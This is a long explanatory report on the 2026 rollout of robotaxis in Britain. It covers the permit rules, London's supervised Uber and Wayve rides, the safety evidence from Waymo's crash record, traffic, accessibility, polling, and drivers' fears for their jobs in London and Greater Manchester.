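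The obvious arrangement in Manchester would be for Pony to be responsible for the driving and Verne for the daily operation, with either Verne or Uber holding the permit. The companies have not announced such a division. Agreeing on one would settle some of the disputes that could arise during a pilot, when the permit holder and its partners have wider duties.

*Automated Vehicles*, the Department for Transport's consultation document, also describes continuing checks on safety data and an independent body of investigators. The investigators could give Britain something like the detailed public account that Americans got after the Tempe crash. Companies whose cars break traffic rules will face civil penalties, and an APS permit will in effect become compulsory for driverless passenger services.

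An 18-month pilot permit granted in early 2027 would run until mid-2028, probably past the changeover to the permanent rules. The company might have to put the same car through a second, different assessment within a year or so of the first. A company in no hurry could reasonably wait for the permanent rules, though the "second half of 2027" is a target, and in the summer of 2026 the government still had large parts of the system to settle.

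### Criticism of the permits

In 2025 the government received 169 responses to its consultation on the permit scheme, half of them from individuals and 25 from local authorities. People who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so the percentages are a better guide to the arguments than to public opinion.

Of the 136 respondents who answered the question about permit length, 52% supported a five-year maximum and 36% opposed it. Opponents most often wanted permits of up to a year while the technology was changing quickly, and one respondent warned that long permits could entrench "flawed systems". A private hire company thought the limit was too short, noting that licences in industries such as water and electricity often have no end date. The government kept the five-year maximum, arguing that companies needed some certainty to invest, but chose short permits for the pilots, which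 63% of those who answered had supported.

That looks like a fair compromise for the regulator, but it is harder on the companies, which have to buy cars, build a depot and hire staff for a service that may have permission to run for only a year.

About 90% wanted safety drivers and passenger assistants to undergo the same criminal record checks as taxi drivers. Safety drivers in taxi-like services are covered because they must hold a taxi or private hire licence, and the government said it was looking at ways to vet other staff who share a car with passengers. Its only change to the regulations themselves allows more information to be shared with emergency services.

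In a House of Lords exchange in June 2025, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Self-driving Vehicles*, one peer backed Baroness Brinton's argument that designers should build in facilities for disabled passengers. The peer also urged the government to act quickly, as many people in rural areas can't drive. The government has since created an advisory panel on accessibility. Permit holders must publish reports on how they serve older and disabled passengers, and DVSA must consider whether a service would help people learn how to serve these passengers better.

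These duties don't guarantee wheelchair access. A company can report that its cars don't take wheelchairs, and the Act doesn't require every car to be wheelchair accessible. DVSA could grant a permit to a service with no accessible cars if it was satisfied with the rest of the plan. The government defends this by saying that a pilot is partly a way to find out what disabled passengers need. But acting on the findings will be expensive for a company that has already bought its fleet.

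Another peer asked who would be liable if a car with no human driver were in a collision. The minister replied that safety had to come first. The 2018 Act is more useful on this question, at least about who pays.

Parliament had little chance to shape the regulations in detail, because ministers used a procedure under which regulations take effect without a vote unless either House objects. They came into force on 15 May, and a Lords committee considered them four days later, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026). The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026) drew them to the special attention of the House, which asked peers to look more closely but did not stop the scheme.

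The government's main response to safety concerns is that someone other than the company will check safety. Announcing the regulations in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, the roads minister, Lightwood (2026), promised independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement. On paper, the rules for driverless cars provide this, and they go well beyond the rules for trials. How well they work will depend on whether the VCA has enough staff who can scrutinise a robotaxi company's safety case, and the company will always know its own software better than they do.

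### Permits sought and granted

DVSA does not appear to have granted any APS permits by early December 2026, and there is no public count of applications. The latest clear report is from 4 September, when Popa wrote that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the process. A company may have applied since then without announcing it.

There is also no sign of an application for Manchester. The companies can keep testing there without one, and could start selling supervised rides under private hire licences.

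## September 2026: the first supervised rides in London and the evidence on safety, traffic and access

On 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve began selling supervised rides in London under private hire licences, without waiting for a driverless permit.

### The service

TfL had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) reported 15 at launch, but Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026) reported 12. The app had 45,000 other licensed drivers, so a Londoner ordering an Uber was very unlikely to get a robotaxi.

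Wayve's cars take UberX, Uber Electric and Uber Comfort orders at no extra cost. Customers can improve their chances of getting one by changing a setting in the app, and Uber (2026) said at launch that more than 140,000 Londoners had signed up. If each of the 15 cars gave 15 rides a day, they would need about 20 months to give each of these people one ride.

The private hire route was the quickest available. Uber and its drivers already had their licences, so the last step was for TfL to inspect and license the cars, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

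### What people saw

Reporters who tried the cars around the launch had fairly uneventful rides. A New York Times report carried by the Irish Times described a trip past Westminster Abbey and Big Ben in which the driver kept his hands on his lap through pedestrian crossings and roadworks. Olivia Solon of Bloomberg rode on a wet morning and saw the driver's hands hovering over the steering wheel, as Popa noted. Hovering hands let a driver react a little sooner, but hardly anyone could hold that position for a whole shift.

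People outside the cars reported worse experiences. Phil Farrelly, a black cab driver, told the New York Times that he had turned into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge in August. Two autonomous cars, whose makers he didn't name, had met face to face on a one-lane road, and neither could get out until the safety drivers took over. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Christian Wolmar (2026) describes cycling past a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently because its software could not work out whether a car being parked was in the way. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic, and driverless cars could threaten Farrelly's income. But they describe the same fault, and the London Assembly's transport committee also heard about hesitant cars.

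The Tower Bridge jam is another case of two cars meeting at a gap that only one can use at a time, but here software drives both cars, so both may wait.

In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, Khastgir welcomed the supervised rides for the safety evidence they could generate. But as in Zagreb, the fleet is too small for its crash record to show much. If each of the 15 cars drives 120 miles a day (a guess), the fleet will cover about 660,000 miles in a year. Average British drivers would have about 0.2 police-recorded injury collisions over that distance. The useful data will be on smaller problems, such as how often the cars block a street unnecessarily.

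### Waymo, Baidu and Pony

Three other developers want to carry passengers in London. None of them appears to have started by early December 2026.

| Developer | Booking app | Work in London | Target for public rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve | Uber | Supervised rides for the public | Started on 3 September 2026 |
| Waymo | Its own | Tests without passengers | End of 2026 |
| Baidu | Freenow, which Lyft owns | Tests in Brent since 28 July, with safety drivers | 2027 |
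| Pony | Uber | On 8 October, expected to start tests within weeks | None announced |

Waymo is the only one of the three that planned a fully driverless service in 2026. It originally planned to launch commercially in September but had no permit when the month began, as Popa (2026) noted in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*. By October, its target was the end of the year, according to Browning. The Greater London Authority has given both 24 and 100 as the size of Waymo's London fleet, perhaps at different dates.

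Waymo will almost certainly miss the later target too. Wright (2026) reports in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that none of Waymo, Wayve or Baidu's partnership had formally applied for a permit by mid-October. Even if DVSA had asked for TfL's consent on 1 December, TfL would have had six weeks to respond, until 11 January.

Baidu's partnership expects public rides in 2027 but has not said whether they will be driverless, according to Mercer (2026), in *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*. Analysts told the New York Times that wider deployment in London might not come until 2027 or 2028, and Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, declined to guess when it would.

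The government had promised small driverless services by spring 2026. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had caused the delay by not producing the guidance companies needed. Kersley, who spent two weeks talking to people at TfL and the companies, found that the causes were more complicated and included infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall. In October TfL still had no date for its guidance. A district council in Greater Manchester would have to do similar work with far fewer staff.

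### The committee's doubts and Waymo's crash record

In October the London Assembly Transport Committee published the results of a months-long inquiry. The committee had not heard enough evidence "to persuade it that London should welcome autonomous passenger services", and safety was one of its main concerns. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, had questioned the operators' claims. The committee also doubted that results from American cities would apply to London.

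The operators have a better case on crashes than this suggests, but most of the evidence for it comes from one company. The strongest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers crashes of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driving seat, up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

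The human baseline uses police-reported crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. It excludes motorways, which are safer per mile and would have lowered the human crash rate. It is also adjusted for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the baseline, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, but this figure is based on a handful of crashes and is much less certain.

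Every author worked for Waymo, which is a good reason to examine their choices closely, but they could not easily have invented the result. American regulators require companies to report these crashes, and outsiders can read the reports, though the mileage figures come from Waymo.

Insurance data show a similar result. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. The insurer Swiss Re supplied the human figures, though Waymo employees again helped write the paper.

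### What the critics say

The London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs* sums up the common objections that comparisons between human drivers and robotaxis are not like for like and that the cars have not driven far enough to judge their safety.

The first objection is partly valid. Waymo's cars are new and professionally maintained, while some of the human drivers were in old cars with bad tyres, so part of Waymo's advantage may not come from its software. Di Lillo and colleagues tested this by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent cars, which have better safety features. The reductions shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. A comparison with sober, professional taxi drivers would show a smaller advantage for Waymo and be more relevant to London.

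*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that a good average safety record is not enough, because a system could save lives overall while moving risk onto particular people or driving in ways that nobody would accept from a human. Waymo's cars in Austin, for example, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which the police would not excuse in a human driver with an otherwise good record. Waymo recalled its software over this in December 2025.

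Wolmar calls the safety claims "flimsy in the extreme" because they only count collisions. He argues that people who switch from public transport to robotaxis will face more risk. He is right that buses and trains are safer per passenger than cars, and a crash rate per mile doesn't measure this. But the crash data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in those cities, with reductions of about 80 to 90% in several types of injury crash over tens of millions of miles.

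### Why Manchester can't simply borrow these results

British roads are safer than American ones, with a little under five deaths per billion vehicle miles compared with about 12. A system that halved the American rate would still be more dangerous than average British driving. Waymo's reductions would be large enough to beat the British rate if they applied to deaths and held on British streets.

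Those streets are harder to drive on. Kendall told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times the roadworks. Kendall has an interest in making Wayve's job sound difficult, but cars in London and Manchester also have to deal with roundabouts and two-way streets with room for only one car, both of which are uncommon in Phoenix. British city traffic is often slower, though, which should make crashes less severe.

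Applying Waymo's results to another company is an even bigger leap. Wayve's cars use cameras and radar without detailed maps, while Pony's cars have nine lidars each and rely on maps. The companies also differ in their software, their training data and how they judge when a car is ready.

In 2023 Cruise, an American robotaxi company operating in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo, published figures showing that its driverless cars had far fewer collisions there than human drivers. That October, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet because its software tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis.

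Waymo's record shows that a robotaxi can be much safer than an average driver, but it doesn't show that Pony's system is, although none of this means that Pony's system is unsafe.

### How many miles it takes to say something about deaths

In 2024 about 1,600 people died on British roads and vehicles covered roughly 335 billion miles, a rate of about 4.8 deaths per billion miles.

Suppose a robotaxi system is involved in deaths at that same rate, an average of 5 per billion miles. The probability of no deaths over *m* billion miles would be e^(−5*m*). Over 100 million miles, this is about 61%, so having no deaths over that distance would be very weak evidence that the system is safer than that.

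To show with 95% confidence that its system is no worse than average, a company would have to drive so far without a death that an average system would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−5*m*) equal to 0.05 gives 5*m* ≈ 3, so *m* ≈ 0.6, or 600 million miles. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 950 million miles.

At 120 miles per car per day, London's 15 cars would take about 900 years to drive 600 million miles. The 2,000 cars that Uber and Pony want in Europe would take about seven years.

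Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for the United States in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, and got 275 million miles. The American figure is lower because more people die per mile on American roads, so it takes fewer miles to show that a machine is as safe as the country's human drivers.

The number of miles needed also depends on the baseline. The British rate covers all roads, from motorways to country lanes. If good taxi drivers on city streets have half as many deaths per mile, a company would need 1.2 billion miles. The result also depends on which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a man in another car. Waymo's software could hardly have prevented this, but a simple count of deaths in crashes involving robotaxis would include it.

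Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on data on injuries and near misses. Deaths should usually fall when these do, but a rare, lethal flaw like the one in Uber's software may not show up in the data.

### Traffic and empty cars

London's mayor wants to cut traffic by 10 to 15% and have 80% of trips made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. A former TfL director warned the committee's inquiry in June that robotaxis could make these goals harder to reach, according to CILT's *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion* (2026).

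The best evidence on traffic comes from ride-hailing with human drivers. Henao and Marshall (2019), in *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled*, used data that Henao collected while driving for Uber and Lyft around Denver. He drove about 41% of his miles with no passenger. Erhardt, Roy, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, found that weekday traffic delays in San Francisco rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and estimated that they would have risen by 22% without ride-hailing.

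The effect of a robotaxi depends on what it replaces. Take a three-mile ride with two more miles of empty driving before it:

| How the passenger would otherwise have travelled | Change in traffic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Uber, with the same empty driving | None |
| Own car | 2 extra miles |
| Bus, bicycle or on foot | 5 extra miles |

London's supervised cars are in the first row. Uber sends them to people who have already ordered an Uber, so they add almost nothing to traffic. If driverless rides became much cheaper, they would add more, because some passengers would switch from buses. The companies can't easily avoid this problem, since cheap rides are also the main benefit a successful robotaxi service could offer.

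Robotaxis might run empty less often than cars with human drivers, because they don't drive home at the end of a shift and a single company can position the whole fleet. But they have to return to a depot for charging and cleaning. Where city-centre parking is expensive, it may also cost less to keep an idle car moving than to park it, since there is no driver to pay.

Driverless cars that hesitate add to congestion in a way that mileage figures don't measure. One stationary car on a narrow street can hold up a bus with 60 people on it. According to Wolmar, Tumlin told the committee about driverless cars in San Francisco stopping in the road because they were too cautious. The worst case came in December 2025, after Tumlin had left his post, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions all over the city. The software could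 treat a dead signal as an all-way stop, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. Too many requests came in at once, and Waymo suspended its service.

The committee wants operators to share data and monitor their empty miles, and wants a limit on fleet sizes. These requests are sensible because nobody can settle the argument about empty running in London without that data, and a limit is much easier to introduce before there are 2,000 cars than afterwards. On 3 December the Assembly went further and asked the mayor and TfL to research other uses of the technology, led by public transport, according to the Greater London Authority's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*.

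### Wheelchairs, ambulances and passengers on their own

The cars on trial in London cannot take a passenger who stays in a wheelchair, although all of London's black cabs can. Disabled campaigners who spoke to Giles (2026) for *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* also questioned the technology's safety and said it diverted attention from making public transport accessible. Most of the public agrees about access, at least in principle. In a national poll reported by Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*, 70.2% of adults said robotaxis must be fully accessible, with features such as wheelchair ramps.

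Some disabled passengers would need more than a ramp, because a taxi driver can also fold a walking frame, secure a wheelchair or guide a blind passenger to the right door. The committee pointed out that the companies plan to remove the driver without a replacement. Robotaxis would still help some disabled people. Guide dog owners, for instance, often complain that drivers refuse to take them. A robotaxi would have no driver to refuse the dog, although the owners would still have to find the car.

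Without a driver, passengers can't be assaulted by one, but there is also nobody on board to notice that a passenger has collapsed or that one passenger is forcing another to travel. The committee heard no convincing plans for either situation. People can also trap a car that always stops for them. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, and the car stayed where it was. A human driver could have shouted at them or looked for a way round.

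When a fully driverless car blocks an emergency crew, there is no driver to signal. San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 cases of robotaxis getting in its way in the first eight months of 2023. The committee heard further evidence of poor coordination, and Wolmar says London has already had an incident involving ambulances. A safety driver can move the car, but a driverless service needs a phone line that somebody answers immediately and a way for firefighters to move the car themselves.

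### What Londoners think

YouGov surveyed 1,053 adult Londoners online for the committee between 12 and 19 June 2026, before the rides began. It asked whether they supported or opposed the use of robotaxis in London in principle, describing the vehicles as "self-driving cars operated for a ridesharing company". It found that 42% were opposed, 29% were in favour, and 29% had no preference or didn't know (Greater London Authority, *Autonomous Vehicles Polling*, 2026).

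With a sample of this size, each figure could be off by about three points, so the lead for opposition is real. That opposition may not be firm, because hardly anyone in London had ridden in a robotaxi. People often warm to a technology once they have used it without incident, though a bad crash would turn more of them against it.

Respondents could pick up to three concerns. The most common were how the cars would respond to unexpected situations (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). Only 6% picked congestion, which worries transport planners far more. Only 17% said they would trust the companies with their personal data, but just 7% picked privacy, apparently because other concerns mattered more to them.

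Neither this poll nor Uber's 140,000 sign-ups is a good forecast of demand. In the poll, 29% said they were likely to use robotaxis, but they weren't given a price. The sign-ups are from people who already have the app and lose nothing by changing a setting.

### Who should decide

TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the committee that TfL cannot attach conditions to a permit it doesn't issue, and has no further role once the cars are on the street. The committee wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits and set fleet sizes when the full Automated Vehicles Act takes effect in 2027. The Guardian reported in November that the mayor, Sadiq Khan, was also lobbying for more powers.

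The government had explained its position in June, before the report came out. Writing for the Department for Transport in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, Connick (2026) said that national permits keep safety standards consistent and that the Law Commissions had recommended them. The older licence categories also no longer make sense without a driver, because a hire car that can drive itself to the customer's destination is hard to distinguish from a taxi. Connick said there were no plans to change TfL's role, but the department would keep the system under review as services grew.

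Connick's argument is convincing for the driving system. TfL, Manchester and Leeds would waste effort by each testing the same software, and most councils couldn't test it. The argument is much weaker for the number of cars, since national officials have no special knowledge of how many robotaxis central London or Deansgate can absorb.

The industry wants the services to start. The trade body techUK (2026) urged the committee in July to support their approval. Waymo has said it is ready to work with London "to earn its consent". Sarfraz Maredia of Uber told the New York Times that public acceptance would depend on proving that the cars are safe and reliable.

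The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, called the September launch a milestone, but Wright describes the new prime minister's team as uneasy about the pace of the rollout. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, is a former mayor of Greater Manchester and supports devolution, so the committee's request for local powers may be better received than Connick's letter suggests. As of September, Burnham had not taken a public position on robotaxis.

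## July to October 2026: drivers' opposition and the evidence on jobs

On 15 July 2026, before Burnham took office as prime minister, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) called on him to halt the planned London trials as one of his first acts, according to Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*. The trials went ahead, and Uber began selling supervised rides in London seven weeks after the union's call. By October, Pony's cars were also on the streets of Greater Manchester, where Burnham had been mayor.

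### What the unions want

The ADCU wants a pause until there is independent evidence on safety, research on the economic effects and proper public consultation. TaxiPoint's *Private hire driver union urges possible new Prime Minister Andy Burnham* reports that its general secretary, Cristina-Georgiana Ioanitescu, says the union is not against innovation. The union also wants a legally enforceable "just transition", meaning support for drivers who lose their work. Highways News' *Union declares "state of emergency" over robotaxis* also lists job guarantees and fair licensing among its demands.

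The ADCU's Ioanitescu wants independent evidence that a robotaxi is safer than a professional human driver before any commercial service carries a passenger. This demand comes close to a ban, because a small test fleet can't provide that evidence from its own crash record. Her demand for open reporting of incidents and near misses is much easier to meet, and the reports would be useful within months.

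The GMB, a large general union with many private hire members, is asking for a plan to protect drivers rather than a ban on robotaxis. Its June conference called for laws to protect drivers from losing jobs or earnings (Morning Star, 2026, *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer*). When TfL licensed Uber's cars in August, the union asked how drivers would retrain and what would replace the lost tax revenue (Parker-Dean, 2026, *Self-driving 'robotaxis' in London 'worrying development'*). On the day the London rides began, it called a move to driverless services "premature" without a plan to support drivers (Parker-Dean, 2026, *Robotaxi plans for London 'must protect drivers'*). The GMB has had a recognition agreement with Uber since 2021, which may partly explain its milder position.

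A third union, the IWGB, wants London's mayor to stop the rollout altogether. It argues in its petition, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), that many drivers already earn less than the minimum wage after costs.

Phil Farrelly, the black cab driver who got stuck near Tower Bridge, wasn't too concerned about his own job and expected robotaxis to be a novelty in London, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026). The unions' fears about jobs depend on the technology working fairly well. If Farrelly is right that the cars can't cope with London, they won't take many jobs there.

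In September the ADCU asked how companies had recruited their safety drivers in London and what qualifications those drivers held (TaxiPoint's *ADCU demands clarity from DfT and TfL over 'human safety drivers'*). This is partly a question about jobs, because supervised robotaxis may move work from existing Uber drivers to people the robotaxi companies choose, although they don't reduce the number of people driving for a living.

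### The official response

The government gave its clearest answer on jobs before Burnham took office. In May the Labour MP Scott Arthur asked what financial help or retraining displaced drivers would get. Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, replied that the government was assessing how the early services might affect employment, TaxiPoint reported. In another answer, he said the pilots would provide evidence before any wider rollout.

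In London, Khan has said that an independent taskforce on AI and jobs, chaired by Martha Lane Fox, is considering private hire drivers, according to TaxiPoint. He said the scale and timing of the effects on the trade were uncertain.

The London Assembly's transport committee went further in its October report, which has a chapter on the taxi and private hire industry covering job losses and a fair transition. The committee's chair, Caroline Russell, wrote that drivers were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". The committee wants TfL to seek a fair transition for them and funding to pay for it, but doesn't specify who would provide the money.

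The GMB welcomed the recommendation and asked TfL and the Department for Transport to start work, including on retraining and redeployment, before robotaxis are introduced (GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*). Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, said London must be willing to refuse robotaxis if they can't meet everyone's needs.

In June, Russell had also suggested a different use for the technology, pointing to Oslo, where autonomous vehicles take people from areas with poor public transport to bus and rail hubs, according to the trade magazine PHTM. Such a service would probably displace fewer taxi drivers than one in a city centre, because taxis are scarcer in those areas, but it would also be harder to run at a profit.

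### How many drivers there are

England had 417,300 taxi and private hire driver licences on 1 April 2026, 9% more than two years earlier, according to TaxiPoint's *Rural 'TAXI DESERTS' expose a missing link in England's public transport network*. The number of drivers is somewhat lower because some hold more than one licence.

The GMB says 300,000 private hire drivers need protection. That figure is an estimate of the number of drivers, not a forecast of job losses. The ADCU's figure of more than 105,000 private hire drivers in London is accurate. TfL counted 105,607 in early May, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL private hire driver numbers show signs of STABILISING* (2026).

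Private hire vehicles working in Greater Manchester are harder to count because national statistics record where a vehicle is licensed, not where it works. Transport for Greater Manchester told a parliamentary committee in September 2025 that 49% of the private hire vehicles in the city region were licensed elsewhere. That was more than 12,000 vehicles, up from just under 7,000 in 2023.

These figures imply a total of about 24,500 private hire vehicles, or roughly eight per 1,000 residents. The English average is 4.9, according to TaxiPoint's *New DfT data reveals CROSS-BORDER taxi licensing hotspots*, so drivers in Greater Manchester already face a lot of competition. The local share may have changed since, because Oldham's total alone rose from 1,311 in 2024 to 2,800 in 2026.

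The number of drivers is probably similar. The Institute of Licensing's *Third of Greater Manchester taxi drivers registered in Wolverhampton* gives an older count of 16,300 private hires with Greater Manchester licences, and a freedom of information request found almost 9,000 Wolverhampton-licensed drivers living in the city region, for a total of about 25,000. Davies (2026), in *Andy Burnham calls plan to 'reduce' out-of-area taxi working 'not good enough'*, reports that nearly half of the drivers had licences from outside the city region by January 2026. That would be about 12,000 people.

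As mayor, Burnham campaigned to ban out-of-area licensing. A ban would make thousands of drivers get a local licence or work elsewhere, so it could disrupt more drivers in the short term than a few hundred robotaxis would. Out-of-area licensing would also complicate any retraining scheme, because Greater Manchester's councils don't hold licensing records for nearly half the drivers who might need retraining.

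TfGM also warned in its evidence that autonomous taxis could cause "substantial job losses" and threaten thousands of livelihoods, though it gave no estimate. TfGM prepared the evidence with all ten of Greater Manchester's licensing authorities, so a council that refuses consent for a driverless service could well give job losses as one of its reasons.

### The forecast of 38,000 new jobs

Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, has said that self-driving vehicles could add £42 billion to the economy and create 38,000 jobs by 2035. PHTM's *UBER AND WAYVE TO LAUNCH DRIVERLESS CABS IN LONDON THIS SUMMER* (2026) set her figures beside the GMB's warning about 300,000 livelihoods. The 38,000 and 300,000 figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would not give the net change in jobs.

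Wolmar complains that Alexander never explained where the jobs would come from, and blames a "hapless consultancy report". The previous government used the same two figures in 2022. They appear to come from the Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, which forecast how large a market Britain might win in self-driving vehicles and their technology. Such a forecast depends on how many vehicles people buy and how much of the work British companies get, and does not estimate the net effect on employment.

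The new jobs would also go largely to different people in different places. Even if the 38,000 figure is right, a job developing Wayve's software in London would not help a driver in Rochdale who loses a third of his fares.

The government published an impact assessment for the permit regulations dated 16 April 2026, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion automated passenger services permitting scheme options*. The committee, which checks the quality of such analysis, had rated an earlier assessment of the options fit for purpose. That assessment gave no overall value for the scheme because too many of its costs and benefits had not been given a monetary value. The work on employment was still unfinished in May, according to Lightwood's answer that month.

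### What has happened to drivers elsewhere

Drivers in Atlanta say they have earned less since Waymo arrived. Atlanta is a useful comparison for Manchester because riders there book Waymo's cars through Uber's app. But the drivers' union has no aggregated data on earnings, only anecdotes and screenshots that members share on WhatsApp, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). A union representative acknowledged that higher costs for fuel, insurance and maintenance could also be responsible.

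Waymo had driven more than 5.4 million miles autonomously in Atlanta by the end of March 2026. If a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year (a guess), that is about 135 years of one driver's work. That seems too little to cause a large fall in average earnings across a metropolitan area of more than six million people. But drivers who relied on the busiest parts of Waymo's area could have lost much more than the average. The union also wants to keep robotaxis away from the airport, where drivers can reliably get rides.

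Wuhan, where Baidu runs a large robotaxi fleet, has had similar complaints. In 2024 a local taxi company asked the authorities to limit the service and blamed it for falling incomes. As in Atlanta, such complaints are evidence that drivers feel they have lost income, but they don't show how much of any loss is due to robotaxis rather than to more human drivers or a weak economy.

Uber's arrival in American cities offers better evidence on how new competition affects drivers. In a 2018 study, the economists Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared cities that got Uber at different times. They found that existing taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% relative to those in cities without Uber, while the number of taxi jobs didn't fall. Robotaxis could have a different effect, because Uber brought in more drivers and robotaxis eventually operate without them. But the study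 suggests looking at earnings first, since self-employed drivers are rarely made redundant and instead wait longer between fares until some of them give up.

To measure this in Manchester, researchers would need drivers' hourly earnings after costs, before and after the robotaxis arrive, in areas with and without them. Uber has most of that data. In Singapore, MPs from the labour movement called in October for closer monitoring of drivers' earnings as autonomous services expand (NTUC, *Autonomous vehicles in Singapore*, 2026). A Manchester council could ask for the same monitoring during its talks with a permit applicant.

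### Can people and robotaxis share the work?

Uber's reply to drivers is that people and robotaxis will share its network. In September 2025, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said he expected Uber to have more human drivers for the next five to seven years because the business was growing, but thought their displacement would become a real problem in 10 to 15 years.

Whether growth protects drivers depends on how many robotaxis arrive and how quickly. Here is a rough calculation for Greater Manchester. It starts from the 24,500 private hire vehicles and makes four guesses:

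- An average private hire vehicle does 10 trips a day, counting part-timers and days off.
- A driverless robotaxi does 20, because it can work most of the day and night.
- Passengers would otherwise have taken a human-driven private hire car for 80% of those robotaxi trips.
- Demand for rides grows by 3% a year.

Drivers then do about 245,000 trips a day between them, and each robotaxi takes 16 trips a day away from them.

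| Robotaxis | Trips taken from drivers each day | Share of drivers' trips | Equivalent in average private hire vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 320 | 0.1% | 32 |
| 200 | 3,200 | 1.3% | 320 |
| 500 | 8,000 | 3.3% | 800 |
| 2,000 | 32,000 | 13% | 3,200 |

A year's growth in demand adds about 7,350 trips a day, enough work for roughly 460 robotaxis. Human drivers' total trips would fall only if companies added more robotaxis than that in a year, although even a smaller number would leave drivers with fewer trips than they would have had without them.

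That threshold depends on the guesses behind it. If the average vehicle does only six trips a day, it drops to about 280 robotaxis. It is also lower in the city centre, where a first service would probably concentrate. If a third of the region's trips take place within the service area, about 150 robotaxis would absorb a year's growth there. So displacement might begin at between 150 and 500 cars. Uber and Pony's European plan implies an average of almost 500 for each city outside Zagreb, enough to give drivers good reason to worry.

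A pilot of 20 cars would be far too small to visibly affect drivers' earnings. The evidence Lightwood has promised from the pilots will therefore be of limited use in judging how robotaxis affect jobs, even if the government learns a lot about safety.

The table also leaves out costs that drivers can't easily cut. Say a driver takes £200 in a day, spends £60 on the car and insurance and £30 on charging and other running costs, and keeps £110. With 10% fewer trips, the driver takes £180, still pays the £60, spends £27 on running costs and keeps £93, about 15% less than before. If robotaxis also push fares down, drivers will earn less from each remaining trip.

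Uber's promise to keep thousands of drivers on its app in Manchester alongside robotaxis is believable, but many of those drivers could still earn too little to stay. A robotaxi costs money while it sits idle, so its owner will want a fleet small enough to stay busy on a quiet Tuesday. Uber would still need people for Friday nights, snow, trips outside the service area and passengers who need help getting in. But the robotaxis could take the steady work in between, leaving drivers with the busiest hours and the awkward jobs.

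Some new local jobs would partly make up for this. A fleet of 500 cars needs about 17 remote assistants on duty if each looks after 30 cars, as Pony intends. If it also needs 25 cleaners, mechanics and charging staff at any time, covering both groups around the clock would take about 190 full-time workers, while the fleet would do the work of 800 average private hire vehicles. Verne could offer those jobs to displaced drivers first, but many drivers chose the work because they can set their own hours, which a night shift at a depot wouldn't allow.

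By the same arithmetic, replacing the work of 20,000 private hire vehicles in London would take about 12,500 robotaxis, more than four times as many as Pony had worldwide at the end of September. The loss of tens of thousands of jobs that the ADCU warns of is possible in the long run, but the 15 supervised cars on Uber's app in London are far too few to cause it.

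## October 2026: the tests in Manchester

Uber, Pony and Verne jointly announced the Manchester tests on 14 October 2026, according to 人民網's *中国の自動運転技術を搭載した第7世代ロボタクシー、英マンチェスターで車両テスト* (2026), a report on the Japanese website of the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily. Six days earlier, Pony had said it expected to start testing in London "in the coming weeks". Its cars therefore seem to have been on the road in Manchester before London, although it announced the London tests first.

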